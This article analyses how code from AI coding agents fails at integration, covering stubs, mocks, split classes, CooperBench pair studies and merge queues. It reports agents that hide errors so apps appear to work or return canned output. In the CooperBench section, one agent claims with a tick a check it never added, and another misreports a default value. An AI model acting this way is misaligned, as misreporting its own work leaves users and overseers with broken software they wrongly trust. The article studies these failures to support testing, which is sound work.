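Some stubs are harder to detect because they return a plausible answer. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five agent tools and sorted the hundreds of failures it saw into nine patterns. In one journal app, a button was meant to send the user's entry to an AI service and show a short summary. The agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so every request failed and the app displayed a ready-made sentence that began "Today was a good day". Someone who tested the button with a cheerful entry might have mistaken that sentence for a real summary.

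An end-to-end check therefore needs an input that makes the ready-made answer wrong, such as an entry about a terrible day. DAPLab also found that agents often wrote code that caught errors and hid them from the user, so the application kept running and seemed to work.

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. With the newer model, many features no longer needed a check, although the generator still left stubs. An agent that can run the end-to-end tests itself could get similar feedback without a separate evaluator. An evaluator also can't judge everything about the whole application. Claude can't hear, so it could find that the record button did nothing but couldn't tell whether a song sounded good.

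### Mocks that repeat a false belief

A mock makes a component's tests faster and more predictable, but it can repeat its author's mistake, as the stand-ins for the clip site did. The following example simplifies SAM's failure, though Raph's account doesn't show that SAM's tests contained a mock like this one.

```python
def submit(workspace, task):
    workspace.create_session(task)
    return "in progress" if workspace.agent_running() else "failed"

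class MockWorkspace:
    def __init__(self):
        self.calls = []
    def create_session(self, task):
        self.calls.append(task)
    def agent_running(self):
        return len(self.calls) > 0    # the author's belief

assert submit(MockWorkspace(), "Fix the login bug") == "in progress"
```

The author of the test believes that creating a session starts an agent. The last line of the mock turns that belief into code, since it reports a running agent as soon as anyone has created a session. The test passes. The real workspace works differently:

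```python
class Workspace:
    def __init__(self):
        self.sessions = []
        self.process = None
    def create_session(self, task):
        self.sessions.append(task)
    def connect_browser(self):
        self.process = "agent"
    def agent_running(self):
        return self.process is not None
```

With this workspace, `submit` returns "failed".

Python's mocking library can build a mock from the real class, so that a test fails if it calls a method that doesn't exist or passes the wrong number of arguments. That would catch many interface mismatches, but it would not help here. `submit` uses only `create_session` and `agent_running`, which take the same arguments in both versions of the workspace and differ only in what they do.

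A mock can also start out correct and become wrong when someone changes the real component. Sample data for tests has the same problem, though its failures can be easier to see. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn) describes an agent that changed the database's rule for when two songs count as the same, while the file that filled the test database with songs still relied on the old rule. The real database rejected the file's entries, and tests failed on several pull requests that had nothing to do with songs. The failures were disruptive, but Meiklejohn at least knew that something was wrong. A mock of the database would have kept returning songs, hiding the mismatch.

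### How often agents use mocks

Kent Beck has complained that a language model will use a mock when the real object would do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, measured how common mocks are. They collected 1,254,878 commits, or saved sets of code changes, made in 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that had configuration files for coding agents. They counted a commit as an agent's if an agent such as Claude, Copilot or Cursor appeared among its authors, which gave 48,563 agent commits.

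Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other authors. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of those by other authors. "Mock" here means any stand-in, including stubs. The researchers detected mocks by searching identifiers in the code for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake", and a manual check of 100 commits found the method correct in 94.

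The gap is much smaller within individual projects. In the 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical share of test commits that added a mock was 27% for agents and 24% for others. Hora and Robbes class this difference as negligible. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the shares were 36% and 28%, a difference they class as small. Part of the overall gap therefore seems to come from which projects agents mostly work in.

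The numbers have other weaknesses. If a developer committed an agent's work under their own name alone, the study counted it as human. Agents may also make larger commits, and a larger commit is more likely to contain a mock even if its author uses mocks no more often per test. Most importantly, the study did not assess whether the mocks were necessary or matched the real component, which the researchers leave for future work. It therefore shows that agents use mocks somewhat more often than people do, but not whether they use too many.

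Developers can tell agents when to use mocks, but few do. A GitHub search in October 2025 found about 112,000 instruction files for Claude Code, of which around 102,000 mentioned tests and only 13,000 mentioned mocks. The project browser-use had a strict rule against mocks, with an exception for language models. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits that added mocks to the project, two of which did not seem to fall under the exception.

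### Testing the stand-in and the real part alike

A remedy is to write one set of tests for the behaviour that other parts rely on and run it against both the stand-in and the real component:

```python
def check_workspace(workspace):
    workspace.create_session("Fix the login bug")
    assert workspace.agent_running()

check_workspace(MockWorkspace())    # passes
check_workspace(Workspace())        # fails
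```

The failure shows that the mock and the real workspace differ, but not which one is wrong. SAM's developers had to decide whether `create_session` should start an agent or the task runner should start it separately, and they chose a separate endpoint. Once both versions pass, the fast tests that use the mock become more trustworthy.

This also saves much of the time that using the real component everywhere would take. Setting up a server for each of 828 tests would be far too slow. A team can run most tests against the mock after every change and run the shared tests against the real component less often, for example once a night and whenever someone changes that component. Boeing could have used the same method for Starliner by running its separation test against both the emulator and the real propulsion controller before the flight.

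The shared tests only compare behaviour that somebody thought to include. If `check_workspace` had merely called `create_session` and checked that nothing crashed, both versions would have passed. Whoever writes the task runner is best placed to add the missing line, because their code relies on the agent starting, but the workspace tests are usually someone else's subtask. Even if the two versions match, the caller may use them wrongly, or nothing may call them at all, so a test that sends a real request through the assembled system is still necessary.

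### Structural failures that ordinary checks miss

The cases so far come from people who noticed a failure and wrote about it, so they can't show how common such failures are. In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) searched more systematically for structural failures, where new code conflicts with something else in the same project in a way that a program can detect without running the code. For example, the new code might read a setting that nobody has declared.

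The researchers took 60 tasks from the histories of ten established open-source projects. Thirty required changes to one file, 20 to several files, and ten across the whole project. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given varying amounts of the project's code, produced 336 solutions. The researchers' own detector found 67 structural failures. Type checkers, which verify that code uses values of the right kind, found two of them. Tests, security scans, and searches for suspicious text patterns found none.

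| Type of failure | Found |
|---|---|
| A function may return nothing, or a file or data field is missing | 29 |
| Two files disagree about what one provides to the other | 18 |
| Code requires a setting that the project never declares | 12 |
| Code imports a package that the project doesn't list or that doesn't exist | 3 |
| Code calls an internal function that doesn't exist in that form | 3 |
| A name refers to nothing | 2 |

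Failures were most common in tasks that cut across the project, at about 45 for every 100 solutions, compared with 16 for tasks in one file and 13 for tasks in several. Giving the models more code did not reliably help. They produced 8 failures in 96 solutions with only the task description, and 24 in 72 with ten files chosen for their similarity to the task. A model given more of a project may try to connect its code to more of it, though Mothukuri and Parizi don't test this.

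Existing checks missed 65 of the 67 failures that the new detector found. The researchers designed the detector to look for problems that other tools overlook, and the total excludes errors that a type checker would catch but the detector would not. The result therefore doesn't mean that ordinary checks miss 97% of all structural failures.

Not every item on the list is certain to break something. Code that reads an undeclared setting crashes only if the setting is absent when the program runs, and companies often supply passwords and keys from outside the project's files. The researchers confirmed the 20 failures in the four smaller categories by hand. For the other 47, they refined the detector until they saw no more false alarms, with no independent check. Some of the largest group are faults inside a single function, so they are not clearly failures between parts.

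The models date from 2024, and each solution came from a single request. The agents in SAM or in Rajasekaran's trials could run their code, see errors and try again, which would probably remove some of these failures. It would not remove failures in code that the agent's own tests never run.

Mothukuri and Parizi also ran the detector on 43 public projects that people had built largely with AI tools. It reported 1,152 failures in 35 of them, far more per project than in the experiment. The largest group, 474, concerned packages that the project did not list or that did not exist. Some of these may be false alarms, because the detector assumes that Python code imports a package under its public registry name, which is often but not always true. For example, code imports the package PyYAML as `yaml`.

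## Two agents writing halves of one class

In Mothukuri and Parizi's study, each model worked alone, so the results don't show the effect of dividing a job between agents. Chacón Sartori (2026) tested this in *The Specification Gap* by having one agent write a whole Python class, then two agents write half each.

A class combines data with functions, called methods, that read and change it. One method, the constructor, sets up the data, for example by creating an empty list of students. Methods often share this data instead of passing it to each other. One method might store a student's score and another look it up to calculate an average, so both must use the same data layout. If two agents each write half the methods, the shared data is an interface between the halves even if neither calls the other.

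### One agent against two

The experiment used 51 classes from ClassEval, an existing collection of programming tasks with tests. Each class had at least three methods and a specification written at four levels of detail. For a class that handles job adverts, the two fuller levels mention adding a position to a list called `job_listings`, while a shorter one mentions only publishing positions.

The single agent saw the specification and the constructor and wrote the whole class. For the pair, Chacón Sartori assigned the methods alternately to the two agents and emptied the constructor, so the agents had to decide how to store the data. One agent had instructions to store collections as lists, which keep items in order, and the other as dictionaries, which find each item by a key, such as a name. A program then joined the text of their methods into one class and ran ClassEval's tests.

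All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Each gave a single answer without running any code. Unlike agents in some other experiments, the two in a pair could not message each other. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples of use | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
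| Short descriptions that name no data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the methods' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The pair did worse at every level, by 30 to 35 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave a similar result on 50 of the classes, with gaps of 26 to 39 points. Its averages barely changed over three runs, but results for individual classes sometimes changed a lot.

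Chacón Sartori concludes that agents can coordinate through specifications, but the table supports this less clearly than it seems to. Going from bare names to full descriptions raised the pair's score by 34 points, but it also raised the single agent's by 33, and the single agent had nobody to coordinate with. The descriptions told it what the methods should do, such as what to return for a student who has no scores. If detail mainly helped the two agents agree, the gap between the pair and the single agent should have narrowed as detail increased, but it stayed at about 30 points. The proportional scores support the conclusion better, since the pair scored 44% of the single agent's average with bare names and 66% with full descriptions.

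### How the halves clash

One of the classes, `AssessmentSystem`, keeps students' marks and has six methods and 31 tests. Agent A wrote the methods that add a student and work out averages. Agent B wrote those that add a score, list the students who are failing and find the best student. Shortened, and with some inputs renamed, their code included this:

```python
# Agent A, with instructions to use lists
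def __init__(self):
    self.students = []
    self.scores = []

def get_gpa(self, student_id):
    found = [s for s in self.scores if s["student_id"] == student_id]
    return sum(s["score"] for s in found) / len(found) if found else 0.0

# Agent B, with instructions to use dictionaries
def add_course_score(self, student, course, mark):
    self.scores[(student, course)] = mark
```

A's method, `get_gpa`, needs `scores` to be a list of records, while B's method, `add_course_score`, needs a dictionary keyed by student and course. The joined class has A's constructor, so `add_course_score` fails when it tries to use a pair of IDs as a list index. With B's constructor, `get_gpa` would crash instead, because it would find pairs of IDs where it needs records. The joined class passed none of its 31 tests, while a class written by a single agent with the full specification passed 30.

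Each half would have failed tests of its own methods even without the mismatch between lists and dictionaries. The full specification gives `add_student` three inputs (a name, a grade and a major), but A's version takes only a student ID and a name. The specification also puts each score inside the student's record in `students`, which none of B's methods use. Both agents named the class `Unknown`, which suggests that part of the specification never reached them.

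Nobody in the experiment checked a half alone, so its figures mix integration gaps with ordinary mistakes. For a true integration gap, each agent would need to have tested its half successfully. That could easily happen here. Suppose `a` is an object built from A's half, with A's constructor, and `b` is one built from B's half, with B's:

```python
a.scores = [{"student_id": "Ana", "score": 90}]
assert a.get_gpa("Ana") == 90            # passes

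b.add_course_score("Ana", "maths", 90)
assert b.scores[("Ana", "maths")] == 90  # passes
```

As with the clip site, each test uses the data in the form its author chose. Only a test that calls methods from both halves, such as one that adds a score and then gets the average, would expose the clash.

### A detector that reads the code

Chacón Sartori also wrote a program that compares the two halves without running them or calling a model. For `AssessmentSystem` it reported, among other things, that one half sets up `scores` as a list and the other as a dictionary. The next table counts a joined class as failed if it passed fewer than half of its tests. Precision is the share of flagged classes that failed, and recall is the share of failed classes that the program flagged.

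| Specification | Failed classes (of 51) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with examples | 18 | 43.5% | 55.6% |
| Full, without examples | 28 | 69.6% | 57.1% |
| Short | 35 | 82.1% | 65.7% |
| Names and inputs only | 43 | 96.7% | 67.4% |

Most of the rise in the detector's precision, from 43.5% with the full specification to 96.7% with the weakest, comes from the rising number of failures. With the full specification, 18 of the 51 classes failed, so a program that flagged every class would have a precision of 35%. With the weakest, 43 classes failed, which would raise the same program's precision to 84%. The paper's abstract nonetheless emphasizes the 96.7% figure, and its discussion treats the detector as most reliable where specifications are weakest.

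The detector also missed about a third of the failures even at the barest level. For example, it can't detect a mismatch when both agents choose dictionaries but name the keys differently. It raised false alarms when the halves arranged their data differently in ways that didn't affect the result.

### Hidden information and imposed preferences

The pair could not see the constructor and had to agree on a design. A further experiment on 50 of the classes varied these two handicaps separately. The figures are averages over all four levels of specification.

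| | Constructor shown | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor lowered the single agent's result by 11 points. Dividing the work between two agents lowered it by 16 points, even when both saw the constructor and were told to keep it exactly as it was. These two effects account for 27 of the 31 points between the best and worst results, and the other four appear only when the work is divided and the constructor is hidden. Chacón Sartori calls the 16 points the cost of coordination and takes them as evidence that the imposed preferences did not create the gap.

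They can't show that, because both agents in the pair still had their preferences. The constructor of `AssessmentSystem` creates a dictionary, so an agent that must keep it and must also store collections as lists has conflicting instructions. A single agent with the same conflict might also lose points, but no condition tested that, or a pair without preferences. The pair's model also ran at a higher temperature, which makes answers more varied. The 16 points include all of these effects in unknown proportions.

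The number of methods in a class did not predict the size of the gap. The easy classes were those with simple data, where it made no difference whether an agent favoured lists or dictionaries. This also suggests that the preferences mattered a lot. With the full specification, the pair beat the single agent on 7 of the 51 classes, which Chacón Sartori attributes to a preference that happened to suit the tests.

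A fair defence of the design is that agents in real use also differ, because they run under different instructions or learned from different code. But two copies of one model with the same instructions would probably agree more often than a pair told to disagree. The main experiment with Sonnet cost $4.83, so the missing comparisons would be cheap to run.

The effect of showing the pair the constructor is better supported, because the agents had the same preferences in both conditions. It raised their score from 41% to 57%, and the average number of conflicts the detector found per class fell from 1.3 to 0.6. In `AssessmentSystem`, the body of the constructor is a single line that creates an empty dictionary of students.

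### Repairing the halves or starting again

In the last experiment, on 53 classes, the pair wrote their halves from bare names and inputs. A third agent, the merging agent, then received both halves with an instruction to combine them into one correct class. What else it received varied:

| Given to the merging agent with the two halves | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Names and inputs only | 52.7% |
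| Names and inputs, and the detector's report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification and the detector's report | 82.3% |

A single agent with the full specification passed 88.3%, so the merging agent seems to have recovered everything the division had lost. The detector's report made no improvement, and it may have done harm when the full specification was available. Chacón Sartori explains that knowing that two halves disagree does not help without knowing which design is right. Running one set of tests on both a mock and the real component has the same limit. For `AssessmentSystem`, the merging agent passed 14 of 31 tests when given only names and inputs, and 2 when it also had the report.

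The simplest explanation is that the merging agent wrote the class again instead of repairing the halves. With the full specification it scored 88.9%, and a single author with the same information scored 88.3%. With bare names and inputs it scored 52.7%, close to the single author's 55.8% in the main experiment. The halves therefore seem to have contributed nothing. An agent that had patched them together would probably have kept some of their mistakes, but with the full specification the merged `AssessmentSystem` passed 30 tests even though A's version of `add_student` had the wrong inputs. The paper doesn't compare the merged code with the two halves, which would settle the question.

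The baseline in this experiment is also odd. Joining the halves as text gave exactly 0.0%, compared with 24.6% in the main experiment at the same level of specification, and the paper does not explain the difference. A wrong class name such as `Unknown` could have made every test fail, but that is a guess. If so, the halves in the repair experiment were worse than the preferences alone would have made them.

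A merging agent needs only the full specification to recover from a failed integration here, because a class is short enough for one agent to rewrite. If a task was split because it was too long for one agent, rewriting the whole result would give the merging agent the same task again.

### Inconsistent code without imposed preferences

In *E2EDev*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested systems whose agents had no instructions to disagree. They derived 244 requirements from 46 web applications on GitHub and wrote 703 tests that operate an application through the browser as a user would. They compared the results of a single request to a model against those of several frameworks, most of which divide the work among agents with roles such as architect and programmer.

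With Claude Haiku 4.5, a single request satisfied 49% of the requirements. ChatDev, in which agents talk to each other in the roles of a software company, satisfied 45% at about 12 times the cost. MetaGPT, which also uses company roles, satisfied 5%. But with an older 70-billion-parameter Qwen model, ChatDev did better than the single request, satisfying 43% compared with 36%.

Four experts also examined 360 of the generated projects. They found that code from a single request was generally consistent, and that missing, conflicting or empty functions were more of a problem in the multi-agent frameworks. This type of failure, which also included missing files and syntax errors, made up 44% of the failures in MetaGPT. Over 43% of these arose because the programmer agent ignored the architect agent's file structure.

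This is evidence that dividing roles among agents can make code less consistent even if nobody sets the agents up to conflict. It is weaker evidence about agents writing halves of one class, because most of these agents work in sequence and see the results of earlier steps. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the inconsistency on too much context. MapCoder, for example, retrieves earlier projects that may have little in common with the new one except being web applications. MetaGPT's results were so poor that they may largely reflect one faulty set-up, in which instructions about tools outweighed those about coding by more than ten to one.

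ChatDev's problem is closer to the hidden constructor case. Its programmer receives general guidance but not the detailed requirements, and its applications were missing more of the required features than those of most other systems.

### Fixing shared decisions before the split

Agents can also choose different names for the same thing. In a project that Saxena describes, one agent named a database column `normalized_key`, while another, which had read the requirements more carefully, used `slug`. A later agent had to write a database change just to rename the columns. Another agent added a caching package, and an agent that didn't know about it wrote a cache by hand, so the finished code contained both. This is only an anecdote, but someone could have settled both the column name and the caching method before dividing the work.

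Making the decision early isn't enough if the agents can ignore it, as MetaGPT's programmer did. A program can enforce the decision by rejecting work that departs from it. *Managing Complexity with Mycelium* (2026) proposes this in a framework for the programming language Clojure. One agent designs the application as a graph of small steps, called cells, and specifies what data each cell needs and produces. Other agents write the cells, and each needs to see only the description of its own cell. The framework checks each cell's input and output when the cell runs.

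According to Mycelium's *Quick Reference*, the framework also checks the design before any cell runs. Data accumulates as it moves through the graph, so a cell can use a value that another produced several steps earlier. If a cell needs `:shipping-groups` and no earlier cell produces it, the program won't compile. If two parallel cells produce values with the same name, the program won't compile until someone states how to combine them.

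For the clip site, the designer might specify that one cell produces a whole number called `duration` and that the next cell needs it. An agent would fail the check if it called the value `length` or returned 180.0, the value that crashed the repaired label. But 180 seconds and 180,000 milliseconds are both whole numbers, so the check would miss the original failure. Calling the value `duration-ms` would at least make the unit clear to both agents, if the designer had thought of units in advance.

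Neither document about Mycelium reports a measurement, so it is unknown whether such checks reduce integration gaps in practice. *Managing Complexity with Mycelium* also overstates when it claims that swapping a real database for a mock makes no difference to the workflow. The order of the steps may well stay the same, but a mock database can accept a record that the real one would reject, just as Boeing's emulator accepted a wrong jet map.

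## Two agents adding features to the same codebase

In Mycelium, one designer designs the shared data before any agent writes code. When two tasks come from different people, there may be no designer, and the agents have to agree on decisions like this while they work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do so. Its agents had an easier job in some ways than Chacón Sartori's, because they could run code and exchange messages, and nobody told them to store data differently.

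### 652 pairs of features

CooperBench contains 199 features for 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The average feature changes 52 lines of code. The features are grouped into 34 pools, and all the features in a pool start from the same version of the same library. Each pair of features within a pool is a task, so a pool of six features gives 15 tasks, and the 34 pools together give 652.

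Each agent in a pair receives a description of one feature and its own copy of the library. It can edit files, run commands and send messages that appear in the other agent's next prompt, but it can't see the other agent's copy. When both have finished, a program merges the two copies and runs each feature's tests, which the agents have never seen. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

If two features were incompatible, the agents would fail however well they worked. To rule this out, the researchers wrote one joint solution for each pool that implements all its features and passes all their tests. They also wrote a separate solution for each feature, and in 77% of the tasks the two separate solutions conflict. Programmers who implement these compatible features without talking will therefore usually write conflicting code.

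### Half the success of a single agent

For comparison, the researchers gave both features to a single agent. The percentages below come from the counts of successes in their appendix.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

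Khatua and colleagues give a paired success rate of 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, around half of what one agent achieves, but their abstract puts the average loss at 30%. The average covers all five models, including two Qwen models that lost less than the others, partly because they succeeded less often alone. Including them lowers the loss, but adding up the successes of all five models still gives 46%. An appendix gives 41% by sorting the tasks into ten bands of difficulty and weighting the bands roughly equally. Nothing in the paper yields 30%. Diyi Yang, the study's senior researcher, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) that agents lose nearly half their capability in pairs, which fits the counts better.

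The single agent also had the advantage of reading both feature descriptions. Each agent in a pair could learn about the other feature only from messages, so the loss includes the effect of missing information as well as any failure to cooperate.

In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent meant an extra feature to build, some of that drop would have happened even with perfect coordination, because more features had to work.

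### What the messages changed

Git, the program most software projects use to track versions, merges two copies of the code by comparing each with the version they both started from. It combines changes made in different places and reports a conflict where both copies changed the same lines.

With a plain Git merge, pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded in 20% of tasks when they could send each other messages and 14% when they couldn't. Messages raised the average over the five models from 8.6% to 10.7%. CooperBench then tries two more merge methods on a failed pair's work. One keeps both versions of any conflicting lines, and the other uses a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts. With these methods added, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks with or without messages, and the average was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without. The messages had mostly prevented conflicts that automated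 merging could resolve, and they took up to a fifth of the agents' steps.

One failed pair was working on Jinja, a library that fills in text templates. Its `groupby` function sorts items into groups, for example users by city. The first agent had to add an option, `case_sensitive`, off by default so that "CA" and "ca" count as one city. The second had to add an option to list the groups in reverse order. Both options belong in the same line of code, and the agents exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, the second agent then added both options itself and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Neither agent noticed the mistake, and the task failed.

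Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents can agree on where to edit but neglect what the code should do. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling agents to prevent merge conflicts, name exact line ranges and divide each file into sections that don't overlap. It also asked them to share their approach, but did not mention names, default values or behaviour.

### Three ways the agents let each other down

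The researchers read 50 failed runs and sorted the causes into three groups.

In 21 runs, an agent knew what its partner was doing but acted as if it didn't. For example, one agent announced that it would call its partner's function `get_global_filters()`, and the partner said exactly where it would put the list of filters. The first agent then wrote its code as if the partner's code would not exist, and the merge failed.

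In 16 runs, an agent broke a promise. In one of them, the agent wrote that it would add a check at the start of the `get()` function and later reported, with a tick, that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the claim and couldn't verify it, because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code.

The remaining 13 were communication failures. One agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer, so both continued on assumptions that might not match.

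These groups describe failures that were visible in the conversation. A single agent fails about half the tasks too, so some of the failed pairs must also contain ordinary coding mistakes. The 50 runs can't show how many failed pairs would have succeeded if the agents had behaved better.

### Newer models and harder pairs

A newer model showed the same loss. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the CooperBench pairs. A single agent succeeded on 26, and two agents succeeded on 13.

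Du and colleagues' own system lets agents turn repeated problems into rules that the system then enforces, such as a review of every interface change before anyone merges it. Two agents using it succeeded on 28 of the 47, more than twice as many as an ordinary pair. They also succeeded on two more than the single agent, but that difference could be luck.

They also exclude 183 of the 652 pairs as broken. On the other 469, their system had a success rate of 79%, a team with a lead agent had 74%, and the best published result for ordinary pairs of agents was 59%. Those ordinary pairs could also fetch and merge each other's code, a documented optional setting in CooperBench. If no agents could pass the broken pairs, excluding them raises every success rate in the same proportion, so the comparison between one agent and two doesn't change.

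*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, pairing requests that are sure to interact. In "contradictory" pairs, both requests change the same code. A joint solution exists, but merging two correct solutions written separately always fails. In "complementary" pairs, the two parts must share an interface, and success depends on one test of both parts together. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8.

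| How the agents worked | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, each also given the other's request | 56% | 83% |
| Two in turn, the second starting from the first's code | 54% | 77% |

Messages again made little difference, but knowing the other agent's request made a large difference. The agents that had both requests used 2.7 times as many tokens as the single agent on contradictory pairs, perhaps because each did nearly the whole job. Working in turn used about as many tokens as working at once without contact, but it takes longer, and Mediratta and colleagues consider it impractical for hundreds of agents. Six other combinations of models and tools showed the same pattern.

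On the contradictory pairs, the researchers also let each agent run the tests for its own request while it worked. Only 38% of the merged results passed all the tests, while a single agent with all the tests reached 98%. The researchers picked these requests because they collide, so the rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary requests do.

### Merges that succeed and then fail

Khatua and colleagues don't count how many of their pairs failed to merge and how many merged but failed the tests, but they do give examples of pairs that merged and failed. In one, the first agent had to turn photos the right way up and the second had to crop them to the centre. The agents agreed on the order, and Git merged their code without a conflict. But the merged function cropped the photo without turning it, so the width and height came out swapped.

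Mediratta and colleagues did separate the two. In 58% of the failures of contradictory pairs working at the same time, each half passed its own tests but no method could combine them successfully. Nearly all of these failures caused a Git conflict, which would at least have alerted someone to the problem. Failures of complementary pairs were mostly harder to notice. In 53% of them, the merge succeeded but the two halves used different names, inputs or forms of data.

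A merge can also break code when both agents have done their jobs correctly. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example like the following, in which two agents change a shop's software. Originally, `price` looked up each price in `stored` every time.

```python
stored = {"mug": 100}
seen = {}

# Change A: remember prices after the first lookup
def price(item):
    if item not in seen:
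        seen[item] = stored[item]
    return seen[item]

def set_price(item, new):
    stored[item] = new
    seen.pop(item, None)    # forget the old price

# Change B: set many prices at once
def set_prices(new):
    stored.update(new)
```

The changes touch different lines, so Git merges them without complaint. After the merge, a customer who has already looked up the mug keeps seeing the old price:

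```python
assert price("mug") == 100
set_prices({"mug": 80})
assert price("mug") == 80    # fails, still 100
```

Without change A, this test would pass. Change A relies on every new price going through `set_price`, and the agent that wrote change B had no way of knowing that. In the terms used for the clip site, this is an inconsistent assumption. Programmers call it a semantic conflict, to distinguish it from the textual conflicts that Git reports. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists two more kinds from older research on merging: syntactic conflicts, where the merged text is not valid code, and build conflicts, where it does not compile. A compiler can find both without any tests.

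### How often real changes clash

Human teams had this problem long before agents did. Engineers at Uber measured it in the code for the company's phone apps, where hundreds of people merge changes into one shared main version. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani et al., 2019) counts a group of changes as a real conflict if the last change works alone and the earlier ones work together, but all of them together break the main version.

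Two changes to the same logical part of the code had a 5% chance of a real conflict, and 16 had a 40% chance. If each of the 15 earlier changes had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with the last one, the figure would be 54%, so the risks overlap somewhat. A change one to ten hours behind the main version had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking it. Before one release, engineers added hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its own tests, but together they slowed the app so much that the release was considerably late.

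Xia and colleagues found far fewer clashes in Django, a Python framework for building websites. They took 417 pairs of past changes that edited at least one file in common, had agents write the two changes in each pair separately, and ran the same tests on each change alone and on the merged code. In 834 runs, only one merge broke a test that both changes had passed alone. There had seemed to be many more at first because the researchers had tested each change only with its own tests but the merged code with both sets, so a change that broke the other's tests by itself looked like a clash.

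The result doesn't contradict Uber's. The Django changes had already been reviewed, which may have made them compatible, and the researchers discarded pairs whose original versions Git could not merge. When they deliberately changed functions that an agent's code was about to use, 105 of 108 merges broke. A short message describing the finished change fixed 82% of the runs. That message came from a template and was always correct and complete, unlike many of the messages in CooperBench.

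### Testing the merged version first

The usual remedy is to test the merged version before accepting a change. Cipriani (2022), in *Repos that always pass their tests*, traces this practice to Graydon Hoare, the creator of the programming language Rust. In a 2014 blog post, Hoare described a system his team had built in about 2001 to enforce what he called the "Not Rocket Science Rule": "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests".

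In many projects, according to Homu's documentation, a reviewer approves a change and merges it into the main version before the project's servers test the result. If a test fails, the main version is already broken. Homu, a tool that enforces Hoare's rule, runs the tests before the main version changes. Jane Street's *Making never break the build scale* describes the simplest way to do this, a program that merges each proposed change with the latest main version and tests the result.

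Suppose changes A and B both pass the tests on the version they started from. The program merges A into a temporary copy of the main version, runs the tests and accepts A. It then merges B into a copy that already contains A. If the tests now fail, B goes back to its author, and the main version still works. Programmers call this a merge queue because the changes wait their turn.

An agent whose change is sent back by a merge queue is in much the same position as the second agent in Mediratta and colleagues' table, which started from the first agent's code and did far better than agents working at the same time. But that second agent often deleted the first one's work, including in 23% of cases on contradictory pairs. Agents that saw the history of earlier edits did this more often, apparently because they mistook those edits for failed attempts at their own task. If the first change came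 with tests, they would catch the deletion in a merge queue.

A simple queue that checks changes one at a time is slow. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 changes a day and 30 minutes of checks for each, the last would wait over 20 days. Rust's first tool of this kind, Bors, was also slow, and the project abandoned it partly for that reason, according to Bors-NG (2017), a successor. Testing changes in batches saves time, but when a batch fails, somebody has to find the change that caused it.

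Uber's system, SubmitQueue, starts testing later changes before it knows what will happen to earlier ones. It can test the main version with A and, at the same time, with both A and B. If A passes, the result for B is ready. If A fails, SubmitQueue needs a test of the main version with only B. Covering every possibility would take 7 test runs for three waiting changes and 1,023 for ten, so SubmitQueue estimates which changes will pass and runs the most likely combinations. It also identifies changes that can't affect each other and accepts them in parallel. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that the system had been in use for over a year and could handle thousands of changes a day. Uber later cut the computing resources it needed by about 53%, according to *CI at Scale*.

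A merge queue runs only the tests that exist. In the shop example, suppose the author of change B tests `set_prices` by setting a price and then looking it up for the first time. That test also passes on the merged version, because nothing has stored the old price yet, so the queue merges the faulty code. SAM's eight pull requests would probably have passed a merge queue too, since none of their tests submitted a task and waited for an agent to answer.

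## Formal contracts between functions that must work together

Given the right contracts, a formal verifier could catch the stale price in the shop example without any test. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its contracts for every possible input. A function's precondition is what it needs from its caller, and its postcondition is what it guarantees if the caller meets the precondition.

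Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research, has a verifier built in. It works on one function at a time:

1. It assumes the function's precondition and proves that the body then establishes the postcondition.
2. Where the function calls another, it proves that the caller has met the other function's precondition at that point.
3. After the call, it relies on the other function's postcondition and ignores its body.

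Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, write that this method lets verification scale beyond single functions because the verifier doesn't have to recheck a function's body at every call. Separate proofs can be combined because a caller relies only on the other function's contract, and a separate proof has already shown that the function meets it.

### Two functions and a missing condition

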